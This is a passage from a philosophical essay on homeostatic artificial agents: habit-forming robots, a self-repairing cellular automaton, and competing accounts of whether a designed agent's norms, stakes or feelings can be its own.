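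A longer experiment does show behaviour maintaining itself. A robot with two wheels and two light sensors spent 100 time units under one of three training programs, which made it go straight to the light, wiggle towards it or turn away from it. Egbert and Barandiaran moved the robot to a random place every 50 time units. Each behaviour lasted longer than its nodes would have lasted without reinforcement. The robot trained to wiggle kept wiggling, although it could have reached the light without doing so.

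In the third experiment, nobody trained the robot. Its controller started with 5,000 nodes generated by random walks, and the robot developed repeated movements, such as tracing a square with rounded corners around the light. Egbert and Barandiaran sorted one robot's paths by eye into five groups. Other robots developed habits that kept them away from the light. Some habits also caused their own end. For example, one robot turned in tight circles that moved slowly towards the light until a different set of nodes took control.

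Egbert and Barandiaran say that a habit disappears if something prevents the robot from enacting it. They infer this from the equation for the weights and don't report a run that tests it. The inference is less secure than it looks, because the equation for the motors divides by the total influence of the nodes. If all the nodes in a region have faded to a hundredth of their former influence, this factor cancels, and the nodes steer the robot as strongly as before. A robot held somewhere else for 2,000 time units would probably resume its old habit when it got back, adding new nodes as it did so.

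The robot would be at real risk of losing the habit if it did something different in the same region in the meantime, because the new nodes would outweigh the faded ones. Disuse alone doesn't weaken the habit's steering in the model. A designer could change this by adding a small constant to the fraction's denominator, so that faded nodes would steer only weakly.

### A picture that repairs itself

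The growing neural cellular automaton restores a pattern in space. In *Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance*, Masumori, Sato and Ikegami (2026) studied eight of these systems, each a grid of 72 by 72 cells. Every cell holds 16 numbers, four of which give its colour and transparency. The same small neural network updates each cell from its own numbers and those of its eight neighbours, without a central controller.

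During training, the system had to grow from a single cell into a lizard emoji. The training program erased patches of some half-grown pictures and adjusted the network to reduce the difference from the target. Once trained, the system maintains the lizard's shape and regrows missing parts without further training.

Masumori and colleagues found that the cells' hidden numbers keep fluctuating after the picture stabilizes. The cells normally update at random times, but the fluctuations persist even when every cell updates at every step, so random timing can't be the cause. Damage to one area moves the whole system away from its usual state, and the system gradually returns. When the researchers suppressed small updates beyond a certain radius and let larger ones through, recovery became significantly worse, so some of what looks like noise helps with the repair.

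The lizard passes the disturbance check, but it was trained to do so. It fails the blocking check because each update adds a change to a cell's current numbers, so the picture stays the same if the program stops updating. The network that repairs the lizard also isn't part of it, so someone could erase every cell and grow the same lizard from a new seed with the same weights.

### How the systems compare

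| Check | Standard homeostatic agent | Digit classifier | Di Paolo's robot | Habit model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the objective | Fails (reasoning) | Fails: it learns swapped labels too (experiment) | Fails: evolution could select for avoiding light (reasoning) | Has no objective, and keeps opposite habits equally readily (experiment) |
| Switch off the reward but not the learning | Fails (reasoning) | Fails: it needs labels to learn and to test changes (reasoning) | Passes (experiment) | Passes (experiment) |
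| Remove the resets | Fails if it can die (reasoning) | Fails: it tries out changes on disposable copies (reasoning) | Adapts within one life, which nothing can end (experiment) | Keeps its habits in one continuous run, which nothing can end (experiment) |
| Block the behaviour | Fails (reasoning) | Fails (reasoning) | The 2008 version should lose its wiring in the dark (reasoning) | Nodes fade, but the habit may revive (reasoning) |
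| Disturb the behaviour | Restores the score (reasoning) | Restores accuracy by changing its answers (experiment) | Restores light-seeking with different wiring (experiment) | Restores the pattern (experiment) |

The digit classifier's reversal result comes from reversing its labels, which determine what counts as a correct answer. Reversing the rule it uses to accept or reject a new learning rate might give a different result. A network that kept choosing worse rates would lose its ability to learn, and that kind of damage counts towards a pass.

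All the entries for blocking are based on reasoning rather than experiments, although blocking is the most direct check of self-maintenance. It would be easy to run on the habit model. An experimenter could train four copies of the two-wheeled robot to wiggle, then leave the first free, hold the second still, drive the third through a part of its sensorimotor space that the wiggle doesn't use, and drive the fourth along a different path through the part that it does use. If the motor equation works as described above, only the fourth robot should lose its wiggle.

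The models that do well on the later checks depend on designers' rules as much as the reward-trained agents do. A programmer wrote the −1 that makes the habit's nodes fade, and without it they would stay permanently. Di Paolo and Thompson's objection to simulated precariousness also applies to these models, because the computer runs the decay rule reliably whatever the robot does.

The habit model has a loop between the behaviour and the mechanism that produces it, which a reward-trained policy lacks. The nodes make the robot move in a certain way, and moving that way keeps the nodes strong for as long as the robot runs. In reinforcement learning, a behaviour survives training because a separate function scored it highly, and afterwards the weights persist whether or not the robot uses them. *Goal Oriented Behavior With a Habit-Based Adaptive Sensorimotor Map Network* (2022), which builds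 on Egbert and Barandiaran's work, describes a habit as precarious but self-maintaining. Within the simulation, that comes close to a constitutive stake, as long as nobody saves the nodes to a file and the loophole in the motor equation is closed.

The habit has its own continuation at stake, which is different from the robot's. Egbert and Barandiaran point out that habits can harm the organism that has them. A battery-powered version of their robot could circle a light until its charge ran out, because nothing in the model connects the habit to a bodily need. In 2014 they were working on adding essential variables, such as blood sugar, to study how healthy and unhealthy habits form. *Using enactive robotics to think outside of the problem-solving box* (2022) lists a study by Egbert and Lola Cañamero on how a body and its habits can share essential variables.

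A warehouse robot could combine the two if it stored its habits in memory that needed power and one of those habits was driving to the dock. Blocking that habit would also cut off the power, so the experimenter would have to keep the battery charged by hand. If the habit still faded, repetition had been maintaining it; if it lasted, the robot had only been maintaining its battery.

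## Deciding whose norms the agent follows

A warehouse robot that reaches its dock in time has done what its owner wanted. Enactive philosophers deny that it has also met a standard of its own, and their reasons apply to nearly every homeostatic agent built so far.

### The enactive objection

Their argument has four steps:

1. A norm is a system's own only if violating it threatens an organisation that the system's activity produces.
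2. A homeostatic agent's policy and set points persist whatever the agent does.
3. The agent can therefore violate its set points without threatening any organisation that its activity produces.
4. So its norms aren't its own. They are its designer's.

The idea that a system's own norms depend on self-production goes back to Hans Jonas's account of metabolism. Di Paolo added the requirement of adaptivity in a 2005 article, "Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency". *Enactive artificial intelligence* (Froese and Ziemke, 2009) turned both ideas into requirements for engineers. Under these requirements, an artificial agent must generate its own identity as a system and regulate its interactions with its surroundings in relation to a limit on its viability. Froese and Ziemke were criticising embodied AI, a school of robotics that gives machines bodies and lets designers build in values to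 guide them. They argued that having a body doesn't make those values the robot's own.

In a 2003 article on what he called organismically inspired robotics, Di Paolo illustrated the claim about persistence with an ordinary light-seeking robot. If someone swaps its left and right sensors, the robot drives away from the light. An observer calls this a failure, but the robot's motors and circuits work exactly as before, and they would keep working if it never found a light again.

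Whether the claim about persistence is true depends on how engineers build the agent. It is true of the simulated forager, whose set points stay at zero through every death and whose trained weights remain on disk. It needs qualifying for the training period, when the forager's behavior changes the weights, although a reward function that the forager can't alter determines which changes last. The claim is false of a robot that loses the only copy of its weights when its battery runs out. So even if the argument is sound, it leaves open whether someone could build an agent that escapes it, and Froese and Ziemke offered their requirements as guidance for doing so.

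The claim about which norms are a system's own is harder to defend, because it seems to exclude norms that people plainly have. A hunger striker is doing badly by the standard of her metabolism but well by a political standard she cares about more. Enactivists can reply that people's activity sustains their habits, relationships and commitments as well as their metabolism. This reply defends the claim by widening the meaning of "organisation", and some robots may then have norms of their own too.

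Seeds raise another difficulty. According to Bechtel and Bich, the physiologist Claude Bernard distinguished the latent life of seeds and hibernating animals from the fluctuating life of plants and cold-blooded animals and the constant life of birds and mammals. A dry seed can do almost nothing for years and stay intact, much like a policy stored on a disk. The obvious reply is that a seed builds its own tissues once someone waters it, whereas a policy loaded into a robot never builds any of the robot. That seems right, but then self-production matters more to the argument than the risk of perishing.

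Another problem with the argument is that the norms could belong to neither the agent nor the designer. Nobody chose the rounded squares that one of Egbert and Barandiaran's untrained robots traced around a light, or the forager's gait. The set points and the weight of each need in the drive most clearly belong to the designer, because somebody specified those numbers.

### Evolution chose the organism's set points

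Organisms didn't choose their set points either. Keramati and Gutkin treat the set points and the exponents m and n as free parameters of an evolutionary process, which eventually determines how often members of a species are found in each internal state. A mouse inherits a body temperature of about 37°C, much as the warehouse robot is given its set point of 80 per cent. If the robot's standard can't be its own because it came from outside, then mice and bacteria have no norms of their own either.

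Keramati and Gutkin connect staying within physiological bounds with the survival of genes. Inherited settings that help genes survive usually keep the animal alive too, but not always. In many species of octopus, the mother stops eating while she guards her eggs and dies around the time they hatch. Her loss of appetite spread because it helped her offspring. Similarly, an engineer might pick a battery target that suits the warehouse but wears out the robot.

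An enactivist might answer that the robot's norms belong to its designers, because designers have intentions and evolution has none. But engineers have deliberately altered bacteria to produce human insulin, and sugar is still good for those bacteria for the same reason as before. If chemists one day assembled a living cell from a written plan, the plan wouldn't make starvation any less bad for the cell.

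### What keeps a norm in place now

A better answer distinguishes a norm's origin from what sustains it now. The biology comes from Bechtel and Bich's account of homeostasis, which describes an organism as a network of mechanisms, each made by the network itself. Some mechanisms build and repair the body, and many more control the ones that do.

Body temperature is an example. At a core temperature of around 45°C, cells have trouble making DNA and new proteins. A mammal that gets too hot widens the blood vessels in its skin and sweats. One that gets too cold may curl up or go into a burrow, and if that isn't possible it narrows the same vessels, shivers and burns brown fat. The nerves, vessels and muscles that regulate temperature are all made of proteins, which the body can replace only while its temperature stays within range, so regulating temperature helps to produce the parts that do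 the regulating.

The robot's 80 per cent has no such support. It is a number in a file, and in a typical robot a flat battery doesn't damage the file. If an engineer changed the number to 20, the robot would maintain 20 per cent indefinitely. If someone could reset a mouse to defend 46°C, it would do so only briefly, because its nerves and muscles would soon stop working.

Philosophers call this an organisational account of norms. Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio develop it in their 2015 book *Biological Autonomy* and use it to explain the functions of organs. A heart is supposed to pump because pumping helps to maintain the body that maintains the heart. A candle flame also helps to maintain itself, since its heat melts the wax and draws in the air that keep it burning, so the account needs a reason to exclude flames. The usual answer is that a flame is a single process, without the distinct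 parts that depend on one another and contribute in different ways to maintaining an organism.

This account explains how inherited settings can be the mouse's own, whether or not anyone intended them, so it answers the comparison with evolution as far as origins are concerned. It works less well for the octopus. A mother that starves beside her eggs is malfunctioning by the standard of keeping herself going, although she is doing what her ancestors did to leave descendants. Defenders of the account have two uncomfortable options. They can extend "organisation" to cover the next generation, or they can accept that some normal animal behaviour violates the animal's own norms.

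The account is also better at explaining limits than targets. A human body can keep repairing itself at 36.5°C or at 37.2°C. Bechtel and Bich note that many critics of the cyberneticists treat set points as changing with circumstances, or do without them. A mouse's organisation clearly gives it a norm against 46°C, but may not favour any exact temperature within the healthy range. Similarly, the physics of the warehouse robot makes 5 per cent charge dangerous, but exactly 80 per cent is correct only because the designer chose it.

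Enactivists who give this answer also have to give up the idea that a designed agent must follow its designer's norms. Their criterion is whether an agent's regulation helps to maintain the agent, and a machine could in principle meet it. The warehouse robot doesn't, whoever chose its set point, because it neither makes nor repairs its own parts.

### A robot with and without a backup

Suppose two identical robots work in identical warehouses, and each stores its policy in memory that is erased when its battery fails. An engineer has backed up only the first robot's policy on a remote server. Neither robot receives any information about the backup, so they will behave identically until their batteries fail.

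By the grades used here, the robot without a copy has a constitutive stake and the robot with a copy has only a functional one. If having norms of one's own required a constitutive stake, deleting the copy from the server would give that robot norms of its own without changing anything inside it, which is hard to believe. Similarly, a frozen laboratory sample of a bacterial strain doesn't make starvation any better for a living bacterium of that strain.

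The puzzle comes from confusing a policy with a particular robot. A policy is a rule that can exist in several places, so it survives as long as a copy does, whereas a copy of an individual is more like a twin. The constitutive grade concerns whether the rule survives. Enactivists are asking about the individual, so the server is irrelevant to their question. By their standard, neither robot has norms of its own.

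Chen and Chen define precariousness more loosely, in order to classify machines. An artefact is precarious if it regulates the conditions for its own continued organisation, integrity or capacity, if those conditions can fail, and if its actions affect whether they do. Both robots appear to qualify. Chen and Chen also classify the food-sharing agents as precarious, because running out of energy ends the episode, even though the same trained network can start the next one. But they classify a simulated robot called Reachy, which learned made-up words for its hunger, thirst and curiosity, as only partly precarious, because it could carry on as before with its needs unmet.

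The definition usefully separates Reachy from machines that can run down. But it doesn't answer the enactive objection, because neither warehouse robot is precarious in Di Paolo and Thompson's sense. Either robot's battery casing, for example, would last without the rest of the robot.

### Whether vulnerability is enough

Man and Damasio require less than self-production. They suggest that a machine might develop something like concern for its own condition if that condition affected how well it could sense, act and think. Both robots are vulnerable in this way because a flat battery stops them, and the file on the server doesn't help a robot stranded in an aisle. The idea fits human experience fairly well, since hunger and fever affect people's thinking, and people care about them, long before either becomes life-threatening.

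But vulnerability is very common. An overheating laptop slows down and turns up its fan, but few people would say it cares about its temperature. Man and Damasio could also require the machine to represent its condition and learn from what happens to it, as the two robots do. Representation and learning would then account for part of the difference that vulnerability was supposed to explain.

Sims asks for rather more. He defines self-concern as a system's tendency, when something disturbs it, to bring about states compatible with its continued self-maintenance. He thinks living systems need three features for this, and he doesn't claim that the three are sufficient:

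- The system controls its exchange of energy with its surroundings, both in seeking resources and in directing how it uses them.
- The parts of its body that meet the world carry information about the world and about the system's own state at the same time.
- It consists of smaller systems nested within larger ones, which support one another over different timescales and to some degree share a common fate.

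The robots do best on carrying both kinds of information. A wheel motor can draw more current because the floor is rough or because a bearing is worn, so the reading reflects the state of both the warehouse and the robot. The robots control their energy only in part, because they seek out charge but never use it to build or repair themselves. Their parts depend on one another for survival only to a limited extent. When the battery fails, the contents of the memory are lost, but the wheels would still work after years in storage. The backup weakens this dependence further, since the policy can now survive the loss of everything in the warehouse.

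Sims's view is therefore one of the few on which the copy makes some difference. He is also more open to machines than Jonas was, because he thinks they may need only processes that function like those of living things, not the same processes. But although he includes homeostatic reinforcement learning among approaches that put homeostatic maintenance at the centre of behaviour, he says current AI research still doesn't address self-concern directly.

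### Norms carried by habits

Other philosophers still require an agent to produce itself, but allow what it produces to be something other than a body. Di Paolo proposed in 2003 that a robot's habits might qualify. He developed the idea with Thomas Buhrmann and Xabier Barandiaran in their 2017 book *Sensorimotor Life*, which treats an agent as a network of ways of acting that support one another and last only if they are used. This account explains the hunger striker better than one based on metabolism, because her political commitments belong to a way of life that she maintains by acting on them.

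In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama look for norms in what one pattern of action presupposes about another. Closing the hand on a cup presupposes that reaching has brought the hand to the cup. If it hasn't, the two actions don't fit together. On this account, that misfit is the error, and it counts as one without appeal to a designer or a history of natural selection.

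Barandiaran and Rama's main example is a mistake that babies make. After finding a toy several times in one hiding place, a baby watches an adult put it in another, but still reaches for the first. They interpret this as a breakdown in coordination among the baby's own goals and patterns of action, so the reach can count as a mistake without being judged by an onlooker's knowledge of where the toy is.

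Suppose someone moves the warehouse dock by two metres. The robot drives to the old position and finds nothing to connect to. Its connecting routine works only if its driving routine has brought it to the dock, so something has gone wrong, whether the battery is at 90 per cent or 15. But any program with two badly matched subroutines has the same kind of problem. For the standard to be the robot's own, the routines would also have to depend on practice, and they don't if the weights are frozen.

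A mechanism like Egbert and Barandiaran's, in which unused patterns fade, brings the robot closer to meeting that condition. The backup then matters only for restarting a habit that has disappeared, since it does nothing to sustain the habit before that. A habit can still harm the body that has it. In that case the habit sets one norm and the body's needs perhaps set another, and the theory needs a way to determine which is the robot's.

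### Drive as surprise

The free-energy view seems to offer a way of finding norms by measurement. Keramati and Gutkin equate drive with surprise by proposing that the probability of finding an animal in an internal state H is proportional to e^(−D(H)). Taking the negative logarithm gives

surprise = −ln p(H) = D(H) + a constant

If the drive is the square of the deviation, for example, the animal is e⁴, or about 55, times as likely to be at its set point as to be 2 units above it. Keramati and Gutkin point out that the free-energy formulation doesn't require a separate notion of reward. On this view, the fact that the robots learned from a reward doesn't count against them.

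The equation can also be read from right to left, so that nearly any drive a designer writes down, including one that measures unread messages, equals surprise under some probability distribution. The distribution reflects the robot's own norms only if it describes the robot itself, and someone then has to decide which of the robot's states to count. A robot that ran flat in its first year and stood in a storeroom for the next nine has spent most of its existence at zero charge, so if all its states are counted, zero charge is its least surprising state.

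The natural way to avoid this absurd result is to count only the periods when the robot was working, but that requires a prior standard for what counts as working. In an animal, evolution has restricted the range of states. The nearest equivalent for the warehouse robot is its designer's specification, and the enactive objection started from there. Unless one treats a restored robot as a continuation of the robot that failed, the backup makes no difference here, because both robots pass through the same states with the same probabilities.

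### Norms as descriptions

A deflationary view rejects the other positions' shared assumption that living things have norms. *Living systems* contrasts the enactive approach with the theory it grew out of, the original theory of autopoiesis, or self-production. On the older theory, living things are natural phenomena like any others, and what happens in them involves no goals, freedom to choose or norms about what would be good or bad. The paper argues that facts about how organisms interact with their environments don't justify the enactivists' talk of purposes.

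A deflationist can accept everything Bechtel and Bich say about how bodies work. Without sugar, a bacterium's metabolism stops and its membrane falls apart. On the deflationist's view, calling this bad for the bacterium is a way of describing it that biologists and doctors find convenient. The deflationist would treat the two robots the same way. Once an engineer has listed which parts depend on which, and noted that one policy has a copy, there is no further fact about the robots' own norms.

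The view avoids the puzzle about deleting a file in another city. A deflationist can also accept the comparison with evolution, because on this view neither the mouse nor the robot has norms of its own. Most people will resist the implication that a starving mouse and a robot with a flat battery have the same status. A deflationist can reply that the important difference between them is that the mouse suffers.

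| View | Does either robot have norms of its own? | Does the backup matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Enactive, in Froese and Ziemke's version | No, because neither produces itself | No |
| Man and Damasio | Possibly both, because low charge threatens how both work | No |
| Sims | Neither fully, though both have some of the necessary features | Somewhat, because it separates the policy's fate from the body's |
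| Sensorimotor habits | Only if practice sustains their routines | Only for restarting a lost habit |
| Free energy | Both, relative to the states that count as normal for them | Only if a restored robot is the same robot |
| Deflationary | Neither, except as a way of describing them | No |

A constitutive stake matters less to this dispute than one might expect, because on the strict enactive view such a stake isn't enough to give a robot norms of its own, and most of the other views don't require one.

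### Whether making sense of the world requires precariousness

Tom Froese once defended the enactive requirement in strong terms, calling precariousness "the original reason why things matter to that individual being" in a passage that Harrison and colleagues quote. In *Against AI Understanding and Sentience* (2023), Durt, Froese and Fuchs argue against attributing understanding to language models and explain the models' abilities by the patterns in human language that they learn from. Birhane and McGann (2024) also draw on enactive theory to reject strong claims about the models' linguistic abilities, and they include precariousness among the things that human speakers have and the models lack.

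Froese has since changed his position. In *Sense-Making Reconsidered*, he poses a dilemma for enactivists about sense-making, their term for the way a living being engages with its surroundings as meaningful to it. Enactive theory had long implied that using language as well as these models do requires sense-making. Either the models are sense-makers despite having no biological body, or such competence doesn't require sense-making. Froese chooses the first option and describes the models as a new, non-biological kind of sense-maker. He thinks the second would undermine the claim that human thought is bound up with lived experience.

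If he is right, sense-making doesn't require precariousness, since a language model's weights are the same after a disastrous conversation as after a good one. Enactivists would then have to either limit the precariousness requirement to living things or separate having norms of one's own from making sense of the world. Homeostatic agents would gain little from this, because a system with no internal variables to regulate would already count as a sense-maker, so regulating them could hardly be what makes an agent one.

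But the second option is less damaging than Froese suggests. Language models learn from text written by people to whom things mattered, and their competence may depend on those people's sense-making. Human thought could still be inseparable from lived experience even if a machine can reproduce much of what people write. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) keep the stricter standard and conclude that language models fall short of autonomous agency, partly because the models are not products of their own activity and don't generate their own norms. A homeostatic agent with frozen weights also falls short on both counts.

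### From regulation to feeling

Discussions of homeostatic agents often move from the claim that an agent regulates itself to the claim that it has its own norms, and then to the claim that it feels something, but each claim needs different evidence.

Regulation is the easiest to establish because testing for it doesn't require settling a philosophical dispute. An experimenter disturbs an internal variable and observes whether the agent's behaviour restores it. The simulated forager passes this test, and so does Mini if someone brings it the broccoli tag.

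On an organisational account, an agent has norms of its own only if its activity helps to produce the mechanism that regulates it. Blocking the behaviour and checking whether the mechanism decays would provide some evidence of this. Anyone claiming that the agent has its own norms would also need to persuade deflationists that this kind of dependence creates a norm, which measurements of the agent will not do.

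Feeling doesn't follow from either. Much of the regulation in a human body happens without the person feeling it. Bechtel and Bich's examples of homeostasis include the regulation of glucose and of the balance between oxidation and reduction in cells, and people have no sensation of the latter at all. Sims similarly places self-concern below the level of the person and says it doesn't involve beliefs, desires or self-awareness. The two levels can diverge, as when an elderly woman wants very much to go on living while her body's systems gradually lose their ability to regulate themselves.

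Jonas would have resisted separating norms from feeling, because he attributed some degree of inwardness to everything that lives. Without that assumption, a bacterium can have a norm of its own without feeling anything. Christov-Moore and colleagues say that a homeostatic drive to avoid terminal states "adds valence" to an agent's time. Valence usually means how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is, but in a reinforcement-learning agent it may mean only that the algorithm, like a chess program, estimates more future reward in some situations than in others.

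In Damasio's theory, feelings are the mental expression of how life is going in the body, so to have them a robot would need a mind in which its bodily condition could appear, as well as a drive. The forager's network represents its nutrient levels in the sense that its behaviour depends on them, but this doesn't show that it has such a mind, because the outputs of a spreadsheet that calculates feeding times also depend on nutrient levels.

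How much more a robot would need depends on one's theory of mind. Functionalists identify a mental state by its causal role, whatever the system is made of. Harrison and colleagues quote Hilary Putnam's line from the 1970s, "We could be made of Swiss cheese and it wouldn't matter", and recount Ned Block's objection that functionalist theories either include systems that obviously have no minds or exclude creatures that might have them. Defining hunger as a state that grows over time and promotes eating is too inclusive, because the definition applies to Mini.

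Peter Godfrey-Smith, whose work Harrison and colleagues draw on, accepts that a robot can learn and perceive in a coarse sense, but says that in living things information processing is integrated with metabolism down to a very small scale. If feeling depends on that fine structure, changing a robot's reward function won't produce feeling, and even a robot that repaired itself might lack it. If feeling depends only on a coarser pattern of causes and effects, a robot might have it without being precarious or having norms of its own.

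Behaviour is weak evidence on this question. Mini announces its hunger because programmers wrote the announcement, and a policy trained on drive reduction will learn to avoid damage that raises its drive whether or not the damage hurts. A convincing case would have to start with people, who feel thirst but not the oxidation balance of their cells, even though their bodies regulate both. If a theory explained that difference and held up in other animals, an engineer would know what to look for inside the robot.
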